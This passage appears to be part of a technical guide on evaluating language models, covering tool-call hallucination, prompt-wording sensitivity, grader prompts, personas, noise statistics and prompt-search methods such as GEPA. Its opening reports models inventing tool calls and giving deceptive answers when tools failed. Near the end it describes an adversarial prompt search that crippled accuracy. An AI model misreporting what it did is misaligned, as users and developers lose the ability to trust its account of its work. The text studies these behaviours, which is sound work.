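Training had a much larger effect. Yin and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use tools, with the same data and rewards. One called tools directly, and the other had to write a thought before acting, much as in ReAct.

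| Training | Invented tools, with none available | Invented or misused tools, with an irrelevant one available | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool calls without thoughts | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Thoughts followed by tool calls | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training with thoughts roughly doubled the model's score on real tool tasks, but left it almost unable to indicate that it lacked a tool. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also raised the rate of invented tool calls. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem only slightly.

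This was a small model, and its training did little to encourage it to report failure. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that developers can change this. During training, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for reporting that it couldn't complete the task. In a later test with broken browsing tools, GPT-5 gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3.

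At that rate, a developer still can't rely on the model's statement that it looked something up. The program that runs the tools records every call and result, so it can check whether a search succeeded before showing the user an answer presented as based on one.

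## How much the wording of a prompt changes the result

Two prompts of the same kind that ask for the same thing in different words can get different scores. In early tests, changes as small as a new separator seemed to move accuracy by tens of percentage points, but much of this difference probably came from scoring programs that failed to recognize right answers. Rewording the instructions usually changes a recent model's average score only slightly, though it can still change the answers to particular questions. Rewording the question itself may reduce accuracy more.

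### Early results

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested the effect of formatting by itself. They gave models a few exemplars and a question, and varied only features such as separators, spacing and capital letters. "Question:" might become "QUESTION", for instance. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. Larger models, more exemplars and training to follow instructions did not remove the problem. A format that suited one model was also a poor guide to what would suit another, so a comparison of two models in one fixed format could favor either by accident. (These tests kept the same exemplars throughout, unlike the ALFWorld tests in which ReAct failed with exemplars from other tasks.)

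*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test cases, in which rewording the prompt changed which models ranked highest. In another study it covers, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 percentage points higher with its best.

### Right answers that the scoring missed

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring caused much of this sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates reworded the instructions, labeled the options with numbers instead of letters or asked for the response in a different way, but did not change the question.

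A common way to score multiple-choice tests is to look up the probability that the model gives to each option as the next piece of text, and count the most probable option as the answer, without reading a response. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", every option is improbable at that point, and the most probable of them may not be the one the model was about to give.

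With this method, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points. The questions have four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. A scoring failure is a much more likely explanation for the lowest scores than a loss of scientific knowledge caused by a new template.

Hua and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each full response with the reference answer, and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. They also report a range of 17 points, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small across 12 templates. The true range was presumably 1.7. The new method also let the models write a full response, sometimes with an explanation, so some of the added stability may come from reasoning before the answer rather than from the new scoring.

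The models' ranking also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from different templates, where 1 means that every template ranked the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Older scoring | Model as grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

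On MATH, the older program already recognized equivalent expressions, and it was as stable as the model grader. A scoring program therefore needs to accept a right answer in any reasonable form, but it doesn't have to be a language model. The low figure for GPQA Diamond comes from four small models on very hard questions. The models probably had similar scores, so small changes could reorder them.

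People also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions (88% on SimpleQA but only 52% on GPQA Diamond), the answers were either all right or all wrong. On the rest, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The averages stayed nearly constant because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Requiring a strict format such as JSON makes answers easier to score but may reduce accuracy on hard problems. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), format requirements lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 5.3 points. A control prompt gave the same information in ordinary prose, so the longer instructions did not cause the drop. The loss is fewer than two problems in a yearly set of 30. An analysis cited in the paper found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and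 another team it cites recovered most of the loss by separating the reasoning from the formatting. Asking for the reasoning first and the JSON afterward is therefore a sensible precaution.

### Rewording the question itself

Users reword questions as well as instructions. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested 34 models on the paraphrases. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly.

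The models may have seen the original questions in training, which would give the original wording an advantage. Some paraphrases may also have changed the task. GPT-4o mini had instructions to complete any sentence fragment, but the task in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, is to find the right continuation of an unfinished passage.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report much more dramatic figures from a system called BenchDrift. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and had a language model reword each one about 20 times on average. Some versions were more polite, some told the problem as a story, and others set it in the world of a farmer or a chef. Another model graded the answers and accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same, so rigid matching can't explain the results. These are the scores of four of the eight models on GSM8K:

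| Model | Right under every wording | Right with the original wording | Right under at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |

Across all the models and benchmarks, the gap between the first and last columns averaged 74.7 points.

Phi-4's 38.2% is the share of problems it got right in all 21 versions, the original and 20 rewordings, not its score on any single wording. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all 21 right only 34% of the time.

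To remove random variation between runs, Thakur and colleagues ran each version once at temperature 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. But if a model gives two lines of reasoning nearly equal probability, any change to the text can change which one it follows, even a change that doesn't affect the meaning. One run per wording isn't enough to distinguish this instability from a real advantage of certain wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026), which divides the variation in scores among questions, wordings and runs, treats its estimate for wording as an upper bound because it can include variation between runs.

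Some of the rewordings may also have been faulty. The paper's main example gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. Phi-4 failed a version that broke the problem into smaller questions, replying that it didn't have enough information. The paper prints that version shortened, without the measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4's reply was correct. A language model checked that each rewording kept the same answer, but no human verified those checks. When Thakur and colleagues used a different model for both checking and grading, the share of problems that models solved originally but failed after rewording fell from 45.9% to 36.2%.

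Single rewordings are more informative than these extremes. A randomly chosen rewording changed whether the model was right on roughly 20% of the problems. Extra whitespace made 11.7% of right answers wrong, and splitting the problem into smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Largely the same kinds of rewording did the most damage across models. Chance alone wouldn't produce that pattern, but faulty rewordings could. Strong models lost more right answers than they gained, partly because a model that starts at 93% accuracy can gain at most 7 points.

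In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset and gave them to five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The models usually handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed.

In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and the model is told to give a diagnosis in JSON under the key "answer". With the original wording, the model correctly answered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With synonyms substituted, it gave the same diagnosis under a different key, which a strict scoring program would count as wrong. With a new sentence structure, it answered pulmonary edema, which is wrong however it is scored.

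Alkaeed also collects results from earlier studies. Reordering the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%, while adding distracting sentences lowered LLaMA-2-7B's performance by 20% and Mistral's by 38%. Automatic rewording needs particular care in medicine because it can change the meaning. For example, one of Alkaeed's own substitutions replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument).

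### Large changes that cancel out

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured the effect of wording on individual questions. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each of four prompts. The baseline prompt asked for the answer in a set sentence, and another left that request out. The other two began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

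GPT-4o's accuracy on one question was 61 percentage points higher with one of these openings than with the other. On another question, the difference was 63 points in the opposite direction. Even if every answer were a coin flip, chance would make the largest of 198 such differences only about 20 points, so these effects are real.

The effects of opening a prompt with "Please" or "I order" mostly canceled out over the whole test. With "I order", the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on most tries was 4 points higher, which was not significant. GPT-4o mini did better with "Please", by 6.6 points. That difference was significant on its own, but it was one of many comparisons, and the better opening was different for each model. These results don't support being either polite or rude to models in general.

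The request for a set sentence had a clearer effect, though only on consistency. Without it, the share of questions the models got right on all 100 tries fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share they got right on most tries changed by only 1.5 points, down for one model and up for the other. Perhaps the models wrote longer answers when they had no format to follow, which made their answers less consistent.

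Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested threats and offers of payment in *Prompting Science Report 3*. These prompts again changed accuracy on individual questions by a large amount, but they found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

Both reports used models that are now old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the versions in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

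Wording is often not the only cause of this drop, because the versions can differ in their objects or layout too (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Random errors could also explain much of it, since a model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time would get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The results show that the best current models still occasionally get easy questions wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about pictures.

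### Rewording the grader's instructions

A model grader also works from a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five grader models with the standard instructions for various grading tasks and four paraphrases of each. For example, in one version graders were to judge whether a response was "understandable", and in another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend".

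On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, repeated runs with the same instructions agreed at 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged 0.40 in the breakdown by task and model, and was 0.24 overall. Ten people who graded with the same sets of instructions agreed at 0.80, so the paraphrases did not change the task much for them.

The graders ran at a temperature close to 0. At 0.7, a more common setting, repeated runs with the same instructions had an agreement of only 0.39. Rewording the instructions therefore changed the verdicts about as much as random sampling at 0.7 would have.

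The wording of a prompt could affect which model appears to be best. When graders rated answers to reading questions from 1 to 5 for correctness, rewording the instructions changed the models' positions in 43.3% of comparisons. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and a Qwen model from first to fourth. But there were only four models and 100 answers in each test, so models of similar ability could easily trade places.

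These results weaken the argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* less than they might seem to. Most of the tasks used rating scales or asked about qualities such as how interesting a reply was, while Hua and colleagues asked only whether a response matched a reference answer. In their tests, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the grader hardly changed the scores, and human markers closely agreed with the grader. *JudgeSense* (2026) also found that rewording lowered agreement less for judgments of factuality (by 0.057) than for coherence (by 0.181), beyond the effect of random sampling. Still, Hua and colleagues never reworded the grader's instructions, so their results don't rule out a smaller effect of this kind.

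Averaging the verdicts from several wordings seems to improve agreement with human ratings. On three datasets, the average of five wordings correlated with those ratings at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Averaging five runs of one wording might have helped as much, but Subasic and colleagues did not test that.

Reasoning does not reliably make a grader less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's behavior against an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the instruction's wording and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models in the same family tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones.

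### Telling the model that it is an expert

Many prompts begin with a persona, such as "You are an expert physicist". Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when the prompt included a mathematics expert persona.

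Personas did help with style, format and safety. In one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly. However, almost any persona improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of two models trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's R1, and a subject expert persona helped no more than a random one. The extra text may have prompted more reasoning.

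*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually raised accuracy or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the persona lowered it by almost 30 points in some cases. According to Penn Today, a university news site, a fourth report in the series by Meincke and colleagues tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and found that expert personas did not consistently raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

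Personas may also make an answer look better than it is. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared responses to 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 expert roles. Personas made little difference to overall quality, but they made the responses seem more expert and better structured. They also made the responses harder to read. A persona is therefore reasonable for setting the tone of a response, but it is a poor way to get the facts right.

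### How to measure wording sensitivity

Someone who wants to know how much wording matters for their own task can find out with a fairly simple test.

1. Write about ten versions of the prompt that real users or colleagues might plausibly write, and read each one to check that it still asks for the same thing. In the BenchDrift study, five rewordings revealed 74% of the problems on which some rewording changed the result, and ten revealed 93%.
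2. Keep everything else the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the task, the content of the questions, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method.
3. Give every version the same questions, and sample several answers to each. Ten versions, 200 questions and five samples make 10,000 responses.
4. Read some of the answers that the scoring marked wrong, especially for the version with the lowest score. If a model does the grading, use the same grading prompt throughout, then repeat part of the grading with a reworded one.
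5. Compare versions question by question, as described below.
6. Report the mean score over all versions and the score of the worst version, along with the number of versions. Run the worst version again first, since its low score may be partly bad luck.

Measuring the effect of wording requires several samples per prompt, because a model's responses vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variation in responses came from running the same prompt on the same model again. The share may be different for factual questions, but with only one sample per prompt, some of this variation will look like an effect of the wording.

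*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows how to separate the sources of noise. Let A be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, x the question and ε the random choices made in a run. Then

Var(A) = Varₓ[E_ε(A)] + Eₓ[Var_ε(A)]

The first term on the right is large when some questions are much harder than others. The second is large when the model gives different answers to the same question on different runs. With N questions and K samples of each, the standard error of the score is

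SE = √( (Varₓ[E_ε(A)] + Eₓ[Var_ε(A)] / K) / N )

More samples reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. If good questions are plentiful, adding questions is better than adding samples.

A paired comparison of two prompt versions uses the difference dᵢ between the shares of right answers they got on question i. The effect of the wording is the mean of these differences over N questions, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N. Pairing removes the noise from questions that are hard under both versions. If the mean difference on 200 questions is 3 points and the standard deviation is 30, the standard error is 2.1 and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the two versions could easily be equally good.

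Averaging over wordings doesn't remove the effect of a particular model, temperature or scoring method. Those need separate tests, and the results should appear beside the main score.

### What chance does to the gap between best and worst

Studies often report the gap between the best and worst wordings, but chance alone can make this gap large. Suppose that 12 wordings are equally good, and the model has a true accuracy of 70% with each of them. An experimenter tests each wording on its own set of 500 questions, with one answer per question. The standard error of each score is

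√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points

The highest and lowest of 12 such scores will differ by 3.26 standard errors on average, or about 6.7 points, even though the wording makes no difference. The gap grows with the number of wordings, so a study with 100 of them will usually report a larger gap than a study with five.

Using the same questions for every wording makes the chance gap smaller. Say that the model always gets 60% of the questions right, always gets 20% wrong, and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its accuracy is still 70%, but only the last group varies from run to run. The variance within questions is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which gives these results:

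| How the experimenter tests the 12 wordings | Standard error from chance | Expected gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 500 different questions for each, one answer per question | 2.05 points | 6.7 points |
| The same 500 questions, one answer per question | 1.00 point | 3.3 points |
| The same 500 questions, five answers per question | 0.45 points | 1.5 points |

A gap of 5 points would be unremarkable with the first method and strong evidence of a real difference with the last.

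By the same arithmetic, the highest score overstates that wording's accuracy. If each wording were tested on different questions, the best of the 12 would score about 73.3% on average, although its true accuracy is 70%. A prompt picked this way, by hand or by automatic search, needs to be tested on new questions before its score can be trusted.

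## How prompt search works

In prompt search, a program writes many prompts, tests them on example questions and keeps the one with the best score. Early methods used only the scores to guide the search, while newer ones such as GEPA also have a language model read the failed answers and rewrite the prompt. Gains on recent models range from nothing to more than ten percentage points. In one closely examined case, the whole gain came from changes in how the model finished and formatted its answers.

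### The problem to solve

Suppose there are n example questions q₁ to qₙ with known answers a₁ to aₙ. Let M(p, q) be the model's response to question q under prompt p, and let s score a response from 0 to 1. The search looks for the prompt

p* = arg maxₚ (1/n) Σᵢ s(M(p, qᵢ), aᵢ)

Prompt search changes only the text of the prompt and keeps the model's weights fixed. The user wants the highest average score on future questions, and the examples stand in for those questions.

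No method can solve this exactly, because any text is a possible prompt and the only way to learn a prompt's score is to run it. The methods below don't need access to the weights, so they also work on models that a company offers only as an online service. Each of them has to settle four things:

- how to propose new prompts
- how to score them, and on how many questions
- which prompts to keep or build on
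- when to stop

### APE: write many instructions and filter them

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction would produce those outputs. Repeating the request gives a pool of different instructions.

APE then scores every instruction on a small random set of examples, drops the weaker ones and scores the rest on new examples. It repeats this until a few remain, then tests those on the whole training set. Scoring 50 instructions on 200 questions each would take 10,000 answers. Scoring all 50 on 20 questions, the best 10 on another 40 and the best three on all 200 takes 2,000. A good instruction can drop out early by bad luck, because a score from 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points.

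On each of 24 simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones. The average score over the middle half of the tasks was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for people. Zhou and colleagues also had a model write variations on the best instructions and then filtered again. This improved the pool as a whole, but the top instruction usually stayed the same, so APE skips this step by default.

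### OPRO: show the model its past scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents OPRO, a method that uses the results of earlier tests to propose better prompts. At each step, OPRO gives a model three example questions and the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, arranged from worst to best. It prompts the model eight times for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible, then scores the eight new instructions and updates the list. The search stops when the model can no longer find a better instruction, or after a set number of steps.

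The best-known result comes from tests on GSM8K, the school word problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 that was not trained to follow instructions. The model scored 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. A separate search, in which a different version of PaLM 2 wrote the instructions, found "Break this down", which scored 79.9%, so there is no reason to think that the deep breath mattered.

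OPRO's weakness is that a score gives little information about what went wrong. If one instruction scores 63 and another 71, the model has to infer why.

### MIPROv2: combine instructions and exemplars

Many applications call a model several times, for example to write a search query, summarize the results and then answer. Each call has its own prompt, but usually only the final answer is scored. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) designed the MIPRO method for this situation in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. Its successor, MIPROv2, is part of DSPy, an open-source library for building such applications.

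MIPRO first runs the application on training questions. When the final answer is right, it saves each call's input and output as a possible exemplar. These exemplars may contain errors, because a model can reach a right answer through hallucinated reasoning, as sometimes happened in the HotpotQA tests by Yao and colleagues.

Next, a model drafts several instructions for each call. It has access to a summary of the data, a summary of the application's code, and some of the successful runs.

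MIPRO must then choose a combination of instructions and exemplars. With two calls, and ten instructions and ten sets of exemplars for each, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. MIPRO searches them with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how good each choice is likely to be. It tries a combination on a small random batch of questions, updates the model with the score, and then favors choices that have appeared in high-scoring combinations. Periodically, it takes the combination with the best average score across batches and tests it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored best on the full set.

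In seven tests with Llama 3 8B, MIPRO beat the simpler methods on five, by up to 13%. Good exemplars often mattered more than good instructions, except on tasks with conditional rules, which are easier to state than to show by example. MIPRO drafts all its instructions before it starts comparing combinations, so it can't use the results to write better ones.

### SIMBA: compare good and bad attempts

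SIMBA, another method in DSPy, focuses on questions that the model gets right only some of the time. These are useful because the model can evidently answer them, and comparing a correct attempt with an incorrect one may show what helped.

By default, SIMBA takes 32 questions at a time and makes six attempts at each, using prompts from its pool. It ranks the questions by the gap between their best and worst scores. For the questions with the widest gaps, it copies a prompt from the pool and either adds a successful attempt to the copy as an exemplar, or has a model compare attempts and write a rule, which it adds to the copy's instructions. It then tests the new prompts on the same 32 questions and adds them to the pool. After eight such steps, it runs the most promising prompts on the whole training set and returns the best.

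### GEPA: read the failures and rewrite the prompt

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) also learns from the text of the attempts. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that a single score discards most of the available information. For example, a program that fails to compile scores 0, but the error message shows which line is wrong. GEPA therefore passes such messages to a model, along with the responses and any tool results.

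It divides the examples into training questions, which supply failures to learn from, and validation questions, which it uses to compare prompts. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a few training questions.
3. Have a reflection model read the prompt, the responses, the scores and the written feedback, and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few questions, and discard it if it doesn't score higher than the old one.
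5. Otherwise, run it on all the validation questions and add it to the pool.

The search stops when it has used up a fixed number of scored answers, and returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

In step 1, GEPA finds the prompts that score highest on each validation question and drops any prompt that another equals or beats on every question. It then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, with a probability proportional to the number of questions on which that prompt is a top scorer. It can therefore pick a prompt that doesn't have the best average score.

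#### One round on an invented task

The following questions, prompts and scores are invented. Each question gives a train's departure and arrival times and asks how many minutes the journey takes. The scoring program reads the first number in the response, so it reads "1 hour 45 minutes" as 1 and marks it wrong. The pool contains three prompts:

- A: "Answer the question."
- B: "Reply with the total number of minutes only."
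- C: "Answer the question. If the arrival time is earlier than the departure time, the train arrives the next day."

These are their scores on five validation questions:

| Journey | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:45 to 11:05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 09:10 to 09:50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13:15 to 15:00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 23:40 to 00:25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 14:20 to 14:55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 40% | 80% | 60% |

B does at least as well as A on every question, so GEPA drops A. B gets the top score on four questions and C on three, so GEPA chooses B to rewrite with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7. A method that always rewrote the best prompt overall would never choose C, the only prompt that handles a journey past midnight.

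Suppose GEPA draws prompt C and runs it on three training questions. The reflection model receives two wrong answers with the feedback "expected 105" and "expected 130". It then writes prompt D: "If the arrival time is earlier than the departure time, the train arrives the next day. Convert the whole journey to minutes and reply with that number only."

| Journey | Right answer | Response with C | Response with D |
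|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 to 12:05 | 105 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 105 |
| 23:50 to 00:20 | 30 | 30 minutes | 30 |
| 16:30 to 18:40 | 130 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 130 |

D gets all three right and C got one, so D goes on to the validation questions. If it also gets all five of those right, it replaces B and C as the only prompt worth building on. The round has used 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 scored answers and one call to the reflection model.

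#### The 2025 results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 on six tasks, including HotpotQA and competition mathematics. On GPT-4.1 mini, the average score was 53.0 with the starting prompts, 58.7 with MIPROv2 and 65.2 with GEPA. On Qwen3 8B, the corresponding averages were 45.2, 47.8 and 54.9.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B's weights with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's more successful attempts. The trained model averaged 48.9, even though training used 24,000 attempts per task, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. Training did better than GEPA on one task, the AIME mathematics competition, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

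The rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite made a large difference. On four of the tasks, GEPA's rule raised Qwen3 8B's average by 12.4 points. Always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four raised it by 5.1.

### RLPE: train a model to write prompts

All these methods depend on how well an existing model writes prompts. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) instead trained a model to write them. This model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, receives ten questions with another model's responses and whether each was right. It then writes one prompt for the whole task, and its reward is the other model's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt.

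The table shows the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b with prompts from different writers. Enigmata consists of puzzles, BIG-Bench Extra Hard of varied reasoning problems, and PlanBench of problems that require planning how to stack blocks.

| Prompt writer | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
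| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |
| RLPE's trained model | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |

The trained model also beat GEPA on the first two tests, but GEPA scored higher on PlanBench, at 50.8%. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate prompt writer for each test, which gave these writers an advantage over general models that had seen only ten responses. On a fourth test not used in training, the trained writers matched Claude Opus 5 but did not clearly beat it.

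Raising the model's reasoning effort is a simpler way to get some of these gains. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at low effort and chose tests because higher effort greatly improved its accuracy on them. They suspect that a prompt works mostly by guiding the model's reasoning. The table doesn't show how much a better prompt would add once the effort had been raised.

### What recent models gain

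In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA in October 2026 on two reasoning models running on Apple computers. Each search started from a one-line prompt. For mathematics, this was an instruction to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box (a LaTeX command that makes the answer easy to extract). For HotpotQA, it was an instruction to use the ten paragraphs provided and reply with only the short answer. The researchers also wrote a longer prompt by hand for each test, then tried all the prompts on held-out questions, 250 from MATH-500 and 500 from HotpotQA.

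| Model and test | One-line prompt | GEPA | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 (exact match) | 85.2% | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 (exact match) | 82.8% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA (F1) | 81.5% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA (F1) | 82.2% | 82.2% | 79.7% |

GEPA clearly helped both models on mathematics. To find out why, Giummarra and colleagues examined every problem where DeepSeek's result changed. GEPA's prompt corrected 18 wrong answers and made 4 right answers wrong, a net gain of 14 problems, or 5.6 points.

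In 12 of the 18 cases, the model had originally reached its 4,096-token limit before giving an answer. In the other six, its answer had been mathematically right but in a form the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt corrected a demonstrable mathematical error.

The prompt fits this explanation. Its instructions are to output only the boxed answer, prefer exact values to decimals, and write a multiple-choice answer as "(C)" rather than "C". The average response shrank from 1,104 tokens to 727. A higher token limit and a scoring program that accepted more answer formats might have produced much of the same gain without any search.

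The cause of Qwen's gain is less clear. With GEPA's prompt, Qwen solved 22 problems it had previously got wrong and missed 3 it had previously got right. The improvement was largest in intermediate algebra, where accuracy on 52 problems rose from 63.5% to 92.3%. The prompt included warnings against exhaustive searches and loops, which may have helped the model finish its reasoning. An earlier run of the experiment produced a different prompt and a smaller gain, from 80.4% to 85.2%, though server failures affected those scores.

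On HotpotQA, the search found nothing useful. With Qwen, GEPA returned the one-line prompt it started with. With DeepSeek, it chose a much longer prompt that scored 1.3 points higher on the validation questions, but picking the best of nine candidates can easily produce a gain that size by chance. The hand-written prompt lowered both models' scores by more than 2 points. When Giummarra and colleagues started a search from a hand-written HotpotQA prompt instead, GEPA ran for almost ten hours and returned that prompt unchanged.

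Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on HotpotQA from 38% to 69%. But their application had to find the documents itself, and the starting prompt for its second search included no guidance on what to look for. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to search for information missing from the first result. This kind of improvement isn't possible when the paragraphs are already in the prompt, because there is no search query.

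Other recent tests also gave mixed results. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested two smaller models on five benchmarks, with thinking turned off in the one that had it. GEPA beat the starting prompt in five of the ten comparisons and MIPROv2 in six. With GEPA, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 40.7% to 51.0% on HotpotQA but fell from 25.2% to 21.1% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. No benchmark had more than 300 test questions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

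In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) found that GEPA helped a single agent on all five tasks they compared. When several agents worked together, its effect ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16.

A search can also find prompts that lower accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to find a prompt that would reduce GPT-5 mini's score on AIME without contradicting the task. The prompt it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the ordinary instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of replacing it with its answer.

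The choice of score matters for the same reason. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, the search will favor prompts that encourage guessing. The HotpotQA prompt that GEPA found for DeepSeek forbids empty responses and includes the claim that "a reasonable guess massively outperforms silence". A score that penalizes wrong answers could lead the search to prompts that let the model decline to answer.

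### What a search costs

Prompt search uses compute mainly to run the model on example questions. The table shows the number of scored answers. Each answer takes one model call with a static or chain-of-thought prompt, but usually several with a ReAct prompt. The figures for OPRO, SIMBA and RLPE are calculated from their settings.

| Search | Scored answers |
|---|---|
| OPRO on GSM8K, 150 steps | up to about 310,000 |
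| SIMBA, default settings and 300 examples | about 5,400 |
| GEPA on Qwen3 8B, six tasks (2025) | 1,839 to 7,051 |
| GEPA on two reasoning models (2026) | 430 to 1,220 |
| RLPE, to train one prompt writer | about 128,000 |

SIMBA's total, for example, comes from eight steps and a final comparison. Each step uses 192 answers (6 × 32) to explore and 224 (7 × 32) to test new prompts. The final comparison tests seven prompts on 300 questions, which adds 2,100 answers. RLPE requires a lot of training, but the trained prompt writer then needs only ten scored answers to write a prompt.

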